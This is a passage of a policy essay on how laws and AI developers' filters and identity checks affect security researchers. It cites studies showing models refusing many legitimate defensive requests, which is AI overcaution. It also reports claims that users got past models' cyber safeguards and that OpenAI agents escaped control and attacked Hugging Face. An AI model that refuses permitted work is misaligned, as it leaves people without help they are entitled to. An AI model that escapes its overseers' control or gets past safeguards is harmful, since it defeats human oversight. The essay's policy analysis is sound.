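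A delay can still be useful, for example if it covers the school holidays, when attacks usually rise. But delays may be getting shorter. Microsoft's Digital Defense Report (2026) says that AI has compressed the security cycle "from days to minutes", which could help criminals rebuild as well as help defenders respond.

### The chance of arrest

Booter customers face little risk of arrest. In a joint operation against them in December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101. A leaked database from vDOS, a single booter, listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks. Even if vDOS had only 20,000 users and all 34 people arrested were among them, only about one user in 600 (0.17%) would have been arrested. This estimate is rough because it covers only one operation, but it is far below the 2% chance of capture assumed for the attacker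 in the earlier example.

Few of these customers took care to hide. Vu and colleagues hosted the police notices that replaced the seized websites, so they could see how visitors connected. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies, which conceal a visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity. Police tend to pursue the people who run booters, because they believe many customers are minors who need a warning more than a prosecution. Customers were protected mostly by this priority and by their numbers, neither of which protects a researcher who signs a report about a flaw.

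Skilled attackers may behave differently. Booters serve people who can't carry out an attack themselves, so their customers' habits are weak evidence of how government hackers or groups that can build their own tools behave.

### Moving to another AI model

Legal pressure from one AI company may push attackers towards another. Microsoft alleges that one Storm-2139 defendant had adapted the group's software to work with Google's cloud service, and that two others had versions for several companies' AI services. The group's customers who lost access to Microsoft's models may therefore already have had alternatives.

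Banned users could also download a model and run a private copy, which no company can cut off. They would need suitable hardware and might have to accept a less capable model. A weaker model might be enough for someone who wants a fake photograph or a convincing phishing email, but it could hold back someone who needs the most capable system available. It is unclear how many banned users make this switch.

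Researchers can't switch to another model as easily as attackers can. An attacker who wants a particular output can get it from any model that will produce it. A researcher who wants to know whether a company's chatbot leaks its users' data has to test that chatbot rather than a downloaded model.

### Clear bans and unclear edges

Selling or buying a denial-of-service attack is illegal in most countries, and so is breaking into an account with stolen credentials. The booter seizures and the Storm-2139 suit therefore show what happens when police and companies enforce clear bans. Anyone who defends ambiguous laws as a deterrent needs evidence that attackers hold back when they can't tell whether an act is legal.

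The closest evidence that the law deters attackers comes from a British advertising campaign. Many booter customers wrongly believed that buying attacks was legal. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues found that the number of attacks on UK targets stopped growing. The slope of the UK trend fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Vu and colleagues report that the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

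The law did not change during the campaign, but more people learned what it was. Confusion about the law had apparently made some customers more willing to buy attacks, and a clear statement of the rule discouraged them. However, the adverts also warned of prosecution, so customers may have responded to that threat rather than to learning the rule. The law was also already clear, so the adverts corrected a misunderstanding rather than settling a question that lawyers dispute.

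Hui and colleagues found that the treaty had no similar effect in countries that opted out of cooperation, which suggests that attackers care more about enforcement than about the text of the law. If so, vague wording would do little to deter attackers who don't expect to be caught, but it could still deter researchers, who publish under their own names.

Some attackers pay attention to the wording of the law. In Hui and colleagues' appendix, a member of a hacker forum advised others in 2008, "Never hack without knowing the laws", and added that the laws could sometimes work in their favour. A hacker who follows this advice might avoid conduct whose legality is unclear, and might do more harm once a court ruled that it was legal. This is the best reason to think that ambiguity has some value. To test it, researchers would need a legal change that affected only conduct whose legality was unclear,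 such as *Van Buren*, and would need to compare how often people misused their authorized access before and after the ruling. They couldn't use counts of denial-of-service attacks, because *Van Buren* didn't make those attacks legal.

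## State AI laws, blocked requests and identity checks

The CFAA and Section 1201 apply to researchers directly, but the laws US states have begun to pass on advanced AI apply only to the companies developing it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws could still affect a tester who uses an AI model to look for vulnerabilities in a client's website, because the model's developer may block her requests in order to show that it is controlling the risk of cyberattacks.

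disclose.io's August 2026 *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* covers ten bills in seven states. Four had become law by then, in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut. The bills create no offences or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for authorized research done with an AI model. New York and Massachusetts set the threshold for a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, so a handful of companies determine the filters that most testers encounter.

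### Which cyberattacks a developer must plan for

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Cyberattack risk that the developer must plan for | Minimum harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 | Bills | An attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| California SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Law | An attack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
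| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Law | The same, but only if the access is unauthorized | The same |
| Massachusetts S 3228 | Bill | The same as California | The same |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Bill | Does not name cyberattacks | 25 deaths |

The Michigan wording is the broadest. It covers any attack in which a model helped and does not distinguish a criminal from a tester with a signed contract. The laws that have passed are narrower. A tester who types each request herself is supervising the model, so her work falls outside the California definition. An AI agent that scans a client's network overnight might fall inside it, because nobody is supervising the agent.

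Connecticut avoids this problem by defining a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system. The overnight scan is not a cyberattack if the client has agreed to it, even if no one supervises it. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* recommends this wording to other states, but points out that a definition is weaker than a safe harbor. Connecticut's developers don't have to plan for authorized tests, but may still treat such tests as misuse. The definition also doesn't help people who test without an invitation.

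### Why a billion-dollar threshold might still matter

Ordinary security tests don't kill 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found high thresholds in all the US bills it compared. disclose.io accepts that, read literally, the bills don't apply to ordinary vulnerability research. But it argues that they still affect this research, because developers comply by controlling any ability that could in theory cause harm on that scale.

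The argument is that a law requiring a written safety framework leads the developer to test its model. The developer finds that the model can write working exploits and adds a filter to show that it has reduced the risk. But the filter can assess only the request and not its consequences, and a request to exploit a flaw in common web software looks much the same whether the target is a bakery or a hospital. The filter then blocks a tester whom the bakery has hired.

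disclose.io labels this chain an inference, and nobody appears to have traced a particular refusal to one of these laws. AI companies were already refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted the bills. The laws that passed also give companies little reason to block someone who is closely directing the model, since they are about attacks without human supervision. They may matter more when a company considers loosening a filter. An employee who proposes this may have to justify it against a published safety framework, while nothing in most of the laws asks the company to count the authorized testers it turns away.

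Regulators could reduce the risk without new legislation by saying that authorized tests are not misuse. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, so a statement from California might influence developers' policies well beyond the state.

### Pressure from Washington and a lawsuit in California

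A federal directive gave companies a more immediate reason for caution in June 2026. President Trump barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the directive was at least partly a response to a claim that users could get past the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

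Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed research by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, on Fable. He found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI restricted the release of its new model at the government's request and strengthened its safeguards, citing uncertainty about the risks.

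Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. The episode still showed that a company may lose a customer by wrongly blocking a tester, while letting the wrong person through may lead the government to take the company's best product off the market.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. These claims concern OpenAI's own experiments rather than customers' requests, so the most direct response would be to contain and monitor those experiments better. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that OpenAI had already isolated risky workloads from its networks and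 reduced standing access to its systems. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (2026), McKinney and Python argue that such basic precautions would probably have prevented the recent breaches.

The suit could still make companies more cautious with outside testers, because a lawyer who expects to defend the company's control of its models in court has little reason to approve looser filters. This is also an inference, and the suit is too recent to have shown any effect on refusals.

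### How often models refuse legitimate work

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals at a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All 2,390 requests were legitimate, but three AI models refused 12.2% of them. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Type of request | Share refused |
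|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system more difficult to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Any request that used words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Any request that said the work was authorized | 21.8% |
| Any request that did both | 50.0% |

Students who told the model their work was authorized got more refusals than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often pretend to be researchers. To check whether students had simply mentioned authorization when asking for riskier things, the team resubmitted the refused requests without these statements, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since a model may accept a request it previously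 refused even when the wording is the same. If the effect is real, testers who honestly explain their authorization get refused more often than attackers who say nothing about it.

The count also includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for AI penetration testing (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), counted only clear refusals and found six in 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, or 0.93%. Its prompts were also prepared tests rather than questions from students under attack. A tester could therefore get almost no refusals or many, depending on her task and how she words it.

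The three models in the student study date from 2024, before any of the four states passed its law, so those laws can't explain the refusals. The models also predate the filters that companies now use. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that asking Fable for secure code was enough to trigger its safeguards, which switched the user to another model. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that they still block some legitimate work, but neither gives the amount on its programme pages. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organizations to track their own refusal rates.

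*Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, relays complaints that the same request could get a full answer one day and a refusal the next, even after a company had vetted the user. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, said testers need more than a list of suspected flaws, because it is hard to know whether an attacker could reach a flaw or do any damage until somebody tries to exploit it. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said the restrictions were pushing law-abiding testers towards downloadable Chinese models.

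### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Anyone can claim that their work is authorized, so a developer needs evidence from outside the conversation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposed vetting users the way banks vet customers. Banks check identity documents and may review past transactions. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlined several ways to give defenders more access than other users, including a scheme for security researchers.

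OpenAI put the idea into practice on February 5, 2026, by letting individuals verify their identity on a web page and companies ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team. An invitation-only programme offered more permissive models. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI admitted that restrictions meant to prevent harm had caused "friction for good-faith work".

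In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding its trusted access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria" and said the company did not think it should centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves". The company planned to rely increasingly on automated identity checks rather than staff decisions.

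OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approval changed the responses users got in May. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used web programming tool, to check that a fix works. With ordinary access, the system flags the conversation, or the model offers a safer alternative such as a version checker. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit. If the user then asks it to run the exploit against a live website, the model declines, but the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber runs it. The request names the website but doesn't prove that its owner has agreed to the test, so OpenAI has to rely on its earlier vetting and on monitoring.

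Trusted Access also allowed malware analysis and reverse engineering. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

The scheme is now called Daybreak, with a Blue tier and a more permissive Red tier. To join Blue as an individual, a tester must have a paid plan, be at least 18 and pass an identity check. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Blue users get fewer refusals on some GPT-6 models, but they need Red to get fewer refusals on Astra, OpenAI's most capable line. Red appears to be for organizations.

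Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. Existing members had until October 1, 2026 to add one. The rule makes sense because a verified account is worth stealing, and the Storm-2139 group allegedly used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service. The key costs money, and someone who loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose her account, but she doesn't have to belong to an institution to meet the requirement.

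### The accounts that lost access in August

In August 2026, five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost Trusted Access, according to SentiSense. OpenAI blamed a technical error and told one of them, "this was an issue on our end".

In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user reported losing access to the scheme without warning after more than a month. Support staff confirmed a technical problem and told the user to verify again. The user did so and received a message saying that the account was ineligible or that OpenAI could not verify the user's identity. Support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. Another user reported exchanging more than 20 messages with an AI support system without learning the reason.

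The apology on OpenAI's help page does not make entirely clear what the error was. OpenAI says it "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and then removed access from the affected accounts. It may have approved some people by mistake, which would explain why they failed the second check, or a fault may have invalidated sound approvals. Either way, the affected users had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of regaining access.

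Nothing suggests that OpenAI was punishing these researchers for their work, and a fault affecting a limited number of users is weak evidence about the scheme as a whole. The lack of recourse afterwards is more worrying. Support can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so a tester who fails may not know whether the problem is her document, her location or her history. A company that loses organizational access can contact its account team, but an individual may have only support to turn to.

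### Anthropic's scheme

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, can apply only for the lowest.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, and checking whether suspected flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organizations, with up to 75 approved users | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development |
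| Specialized Access | Organizations, with up to 25 approved users | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |

An individual applicant needs a paid plan and government photo ID, has to describe her security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, extortion, physical damage or the mass destruction of data.

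The evidence for Red Team Access is harder for a small operator to provide. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation, or with recent public credit in its own name for finding a vulnerability. Without either, it must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two testers with offensive security certificates. A consultant who works alone could meet the registration requirement but not the one for two testers. Her access also wouldn't automatically cover work for clients, because Anthropic approves each such service separately.

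These rules favour people with a public record even when the process is quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved three hours later. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with published work tied to a specific organization. This impression comes from only a few cases, but it matches the evidence Anthropic now requests for its middle tier.

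Anthropic gives more reasons for refusal than OpenAI does. In an October version of its page, Anthropic said it considers the risk that an organization's legal environment could let somebody force the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. An organization abroad that does careful, lawful work could therefore still be refused because of where it operates.

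### Whom the checks let through

Identity checks put attackers at a disadvantage, because someone planning a crime has good reason not to send a company their passport and then type the plan into an account it monitors. Suppose 950 testers and 50 attackers want help writing exploits, and 70% of the testers but only 10% of the attackers apply and pass. The company approves 665 testers and five attackers, so the attackers' share falls from 5% to 0.7%. But 285 testers remain blocked. If the other 45 attackers switch to models they can download, the checks will have restricted testers more than attackers.

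Identity checks also don't show what a user intends or whose systems the user has permission to test. Nathan Van Buren, the police sergeant who ran a licence-plate search for money, would have passed one. Monitoring might catch such a user later, and his verified name would make him easier to prosecute.

Monitoring also has drawbacks for researchers. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data unless they have an exemption, so details of an unfixed flaw may remain on its servers. Antipov reports that Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, keeps the search for flaws and exploit development on local systems to avoid leaks. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym can join either company's scheme, but the company will know her name.

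The lower tiers mostly separate people who can prove their identity from people who can't or won't. An independent tester with a passport, a paid account and an address in a supported country has a reasonable chance of getting access. OpenAI plans to admit thousands of individuals, which suggests that it does not reserve basic access for the well-connected. People who are under 18, want to stay anonymous or live in an unsupported country lose out, although none of these traits shows bad intent.

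At the higher tiers, institutional connections matter much more. Of the 17 participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), eight were banks or investment firms, and most of the others were established technology and security companies. It makes sense to start with them because they protect systems that many people use and can answer for their staff. Smaller organizations may also benefit. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved security vendors can build Trusted Access into the products they sell. But buying such a product does not let a customer investigate whatever she likes.

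Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many applicants it rejects, where those applicants live, or how many approved users it later catches attacking someone. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how well the checks separate testers from attackers. The companies could start by counting rejected applicants who later receive public credit for finding vulnerabilities.

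## Countries that protect researchers by law

An AI company can check a tester's identity and approve her work, but a court could still convict her of hacking if she tests somebody else's system without permission. A statutory defence in criminal law would prevent this, because courts must apply it to anyone who meets its conditions, even if the system's owner objects. Belgium and Portugal have passed laws that protect researchers in this way, Britain has promised one, and Germany drafted one in 2024.

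### Belgium's 24-hour rule

Belgium's protection took effect on February 15, 2023. It covers researchers even when the organization they test has not consented, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide. A 2024 law kept the original conditions and described them in more detail. Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law* adds that companies as well as individuals can rely on the protection, and that it applies to any digital product or service.

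The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, the national authority that receives the reports, says a researcher's actions must be necessary and proportionate to verify a flaw and report it. Depending on the context, these can include entering a system without permission, copying data, intercepting communications or writing hacking tools. The Centre normally rules out malware, phishing, password theft, deleting data and flooding a service with traffic. Once a researcher can demonstrate the flaw, she may not go on to test how far into the system it leads.

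After finding a flaw, a researcher has 24 hours to send a short notice to both the organization and the Centre, and 72 hours to send a full description with steps to reproduce the flaw. Both periods start when she should reasonably have known that she had found something, allowing for time to investigate. If she misses either deadline, she loses the protection. The Centre recommends keeping logs and reporting before the organization starts blocking her or the police open an investigation.

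The researcher may not try to sell the finding, even to the organization with the flaw, unless they agreed on a reward beforehand. The students in Malta who asked FreeHour whether they might qualify for a bounty could have had trouble meeting this condition.

If a researcher comes across personal data, she must collect as little as possible, store it securely and delete it when the procedure ends. EU data protection law makes her responsible for it until then. If she loses data in a way that could put people at risk, she has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

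The Belgian rules take much of the discretion away from the company but give some of it to officials. A researcher needs the Centre's consent to publish details that identify the flaw or the organization, but she may assume it has no objection if it hasn't decided within 90 days of her request. She also needs a written agreement before testing the police, the intelligence services, the most sensitive nuclear sites and a few other bodies. The Centre can review whether she met the conditions, but only the judicial authorities can decide whether she did. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) called civil liability and the meaning of "necessary" and "proportionate" grey areas. The Centre's examples have since made the two terms clearer, but their meaning still depends on context.

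### Portugal's ban on extra profit

Portugal added a similar protection, Article 8.º-A, to its cybercrime law. The decree appeared on December 4, 2025 and took effect on April 3, 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues' *New legal framework for cibersecurity*. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) explains that researchers may escape punishment for unauthorized access and data interception if they act solely to identify vulnerabilities and strengthen security.

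The researcher must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. She may not disrupt the service, alter data or break data protection law, and she must delete any data she obtained within ten days of the fix. The law itself lists banned techniques such as phishing and password theft, whereas Belgium's list is guidance. But "immediately" is less clear than a 24-hour deadline, because a researcher who finds a flaw at midnight can't be sure that reporting it the next afternoon is soon enough.

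Portugal's law, like the US rules, uses the word "solely", but it allows ordinary professional pay while banning other financial gain. A salaried tester is therefore legally safer than an independent one who hopes a company will reward her.

### Germany's draft after the Modern Solution case

In 2021, a German programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a company whose software connected shops to online marketplaces. In the software, he found a readable password to a database with details of about 700,000 shoppers. After the flaw became public, police searched his home, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000. A higher court upheld the conviction in November 2024.

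The German Justice Ministry published a draft exemption the same month. Under the draft, access would not count as unauthorized if it was necessary to find a flaw and the person intended to report that flaw to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity agency. The governing coalition collapsed within days, before parliament could pass the draft. The coalition that took office in 2025 also promised legal certainty for security researchers, but it is unclear how close Germany is to a new law.

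The draft relied on the researcher's intention and did not set a deadline in hours. This would help a careful researcher who takes four days to write a good report, but it would also make it easier for an attacker caught on the second day to claim he was about to report the flaw.

### Britain's 300 eligible testers

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and has no defence for security research. On December 3, 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", according to *Security Minister* (2025) by the CyberUp Campaign, an industry effort to reform the Act. In February 2026, opposition MPs proposed formal reviews of the Act but withdrew the proposals after ministers gave assurances about the government's plans, according to the campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments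 withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, included reform of the Act. DLA Piper's *UK* (2026) notes that the government also intends to give law enforcement new powers. Ministers expect to make the changes through a National Security Bill, but they do not appear to have introduced it yet.

The planned defence is much narrower than campaigners wanted. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people briefed on the plan, that it would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Commercial services outside Britain already do this continuously. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a vulnerability, so she could not confirm that it was real or find out how serious it was. System owners often demand that proof before they act.

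A researcher would also have to be a British national accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. Officials said about 300 people held this accreditation, or roughly 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 people in the sector. Critics called the requirement "pay to play" because it could exclude academics, hobbyists, bug bounty hunters and staff at small firms. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, said rules based on professional status would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

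In the earlier example of 100 testers, protecting 0.4% of them would bring back less than one person on average. Accredited testers probably also need the defence least, since established professionals mostly work for clients who have given permission. The Home Office said it would keep refining the proposal with the industry, so the final bill may be broader.

### The loophole argument

British ministers have mainly objected that criminals could also use a defence meant for researchers. In January 2024, Chris Philp, then a Home Office minister, told MPs that the government had to avoid creating a defence that "cyber-criminals or hostile state actors could exploit" (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 52*). The science minister Patrick Vallance made a similar argument against two later amendments (Computer Weekly, *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws*). In a House of Lords debate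 in March 2026, another speaker warned of a "perverse incentive" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Jarvis supports reform, but said in a written answer that it must not weaken law enforcement's ability to act against criminals (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Written evidence published by the UK Parliament sets out a defence that would require the accused to prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. Someone who sold a security flaw to a gang would find that hard. But an activist who broke into an oil company's email might try to argue public interest, and a careful researcher could not know beforehand whether a jury would accept her case.

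The loophole argument is weaker against Belgium's conditions, because an attacker can't easily meet them after an arrest. Someone caught with stolen data after telling nobody for a month has missed both reporting deadlines. An attacker could report a flaw on time and secretly keep the data, but would have no defence if investigators discovered that he had used or sold it.

Ministers have also argued that guidance to prosecutors may be enough. In February 2024, one told the Lords that most of Britain's like-minded partners relied on such guidance and had no statutory defence, citing the US charging policy as an example (Parallel Parliament, *Computer Systems*, 2024). Portugal has since changed its law. The Record reports that a British researcher told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would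 consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can build a business, buy professional insurance or instruct colleagues based on such an assurance.

Some British firms already route sensitive research through countries with clearer laws, according to industry bodies. The Act may push their research abroad rather than stop it. Independent researchers without a foreign office don't have that option.

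### A chatbot on a server abroad

The researcher whose AI email assistant described a stranger's biopsy would need to repeat her request to find out whether the details were real. If repeating it counted as unauthorized access, her legal position would depend on the country.

| Law or proposal | Could she repeat the request? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Probably | Whether the assistant runs on computers in Belgium |
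| Portugal | Probably | Whether handling a stranger's medical details breaks data protection law |
| Germany's 2024 draft | Probably | Whether a court would believe that she meant to report the leak |
| Britain's 2026 proposal | No | It covers only scanning, and she would have to stop at the first sign of a flaw |

Belgian protection depends on where the computers are, not where the company has its headquarters. This is a serious problem for research on hosted models, because an AI company may run the same assistant in several countries and send each request to whichever data centre has spare capacity. A researcher in Brussels may therefore not know whether she qualifies, even though the law's conditions are clear. If the system is partly abroad, the law protects her only in Belgium, so an American company could still sue her in the United States.

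The requirement to keep tests small also fits AI models poorly, because a good flaw report includes how often the model misbehaves. A researcher who runs 100 attempts to measure how often a model leaks strangers' details might collect many more details than she needs to prove the leak exists.

Belgium's law, like the Justice Department's policy, may not cover research on a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, because the Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A researcher can often study this behaviour through ordinary conversation, without unauthorised access, so she may not need a defence against hacking charges. Her larger risk is losing her account, which Belgium's conditions do not require the company to keep open.

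The British proposal would require accredited people to carry out tests personally, but it does not address AI agents that search for flaws on their own. One industry commentator quoted by Computer Weekly argued that researchers who use such tools risk criminal liability under the 1990 Act, while their adversaries face no equivalent obstacle.

### Have these laws brought more reports?

Belgium offers the best chance of measuring the effect of legal protection because its protection is nearly four years old. However, in its explanation of the procedure, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium doesn't say how many reports it has received or how many prosecutions the law has prevented. Even a large increase in reports would be hard to attribute to the law, because the EU was tightening its cybersecurity rules over the same period, which could also have increased reports by making organizations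 pay more attention to them. A useful study would compare reports in Belgium with those in a neighbouring country that did not change its law, and check how many came from people who had previously kept quiet.

Industry groups told The Record that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States had less restrictive rules than Britain and had not reported that those rules made cybercriminals harder to prosecute. This is weak evidence that a statutory defence is safe, because the United States relies partly on a charging policy and Germany is a strange example of a permissive country after the Modern Solution conviction.

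Legal protection may also achieve little if researchers can't find anyone to receive a report. Chile has a legal safe harbour for good-faith research, but Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, found that only 16 of the 915 organizations the country designates as vital published a standard contact file for reporting flaws. None of the four largest banks had one. The count may miss organizations that list a security address elsewhere on their websites. Mellafe argues that clear channels would increase reporting, but did not test this. Belgium partly avoids the problem because its Centre accepts reports itself, even anonymous ones.

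### The EU's clause on outside evaluators

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with company retaliation, including account closures. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models that pose systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm. They can exempt a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed.

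A company that signs also promises not to retaliate, by legal or technical means, over an evaluator's tests or published findings, provided that the evaluator:

- does not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without express permission;
- does not deliberately access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and if she does access any, collects only what is necessary, does not pass it on and deletes it as soon as the law allows;
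- does not deliberately use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security;
- does not use the findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain, though disclosure under an agreed policy and timetable does not count as a threat;
- follows the company's published disclosure procedure, which may not hold back publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

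This comes close to the two promises that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024, since closing an account would be a technical form of retaliation. The 30 business days, or about six weeks, are shorter than the 90 days they proposed. But the company selects the evaluators using its own published criteria, and the clause doesn't protect someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account unless the company accepts her as an evaluator. The code doesn't bind prosecutors either, so a Belgian evaluator might need both the company's promise and her country's criminal defence.

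### When a clear ban stops the test

The law clearly forbids some tests. To find out whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children, a researcher has to try to make one. British law bans making or possessing such images, including realistic ones made with AI. When the government announced a change to the law in November 2025, it acknowledged that the risk of prosecution kept developers from testing their own models for this.

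The result resembles what happens under the clear, strict rule in the example of the 100 testers, where every tester quits. A developer that obeys the law can't check its safeguards directly, while an offender can try the same prompts in private. Yet a general defence for good-faith researchers would be dangerous, because the images cause harm, particularly when they show a real child, and a collector could claim to be doing research.

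Britain decided to authorize particular testers instead. Ministers can approve AI developers and child protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models produce this material. The scheme also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government planned for experts to help design safeguards for the material and for the testers' wellbeing. It proposed the scheme as an amendment to the bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Peers had tried to add a defence for security researchers to the same bill.

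Choosing testers by identity makes more sense here than for ordinary security research. A handful of organizations with secure facilities could test the major models, and each additional tester would mean more illegal images to store and destroy. An independent researcher who suspects that a model is unsafe could not test it herself and would have to report her suspicion to an approved organization.

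US federal law had no comparable scheme when Britain announced its own. It bans possessing AI-generated images that look like real child sexual abuse, with a narrow defence for someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. The defence may protect a researcher whose model unexpectedly produces one image, but not a researcher whose planned test produces dozens. Developers can check separately whether a model generates adult nudity and whether it generates ordinary pictures of children. If it does both, it may be able to combine them, but these checks can't show whether a filter meant to block the combination works.
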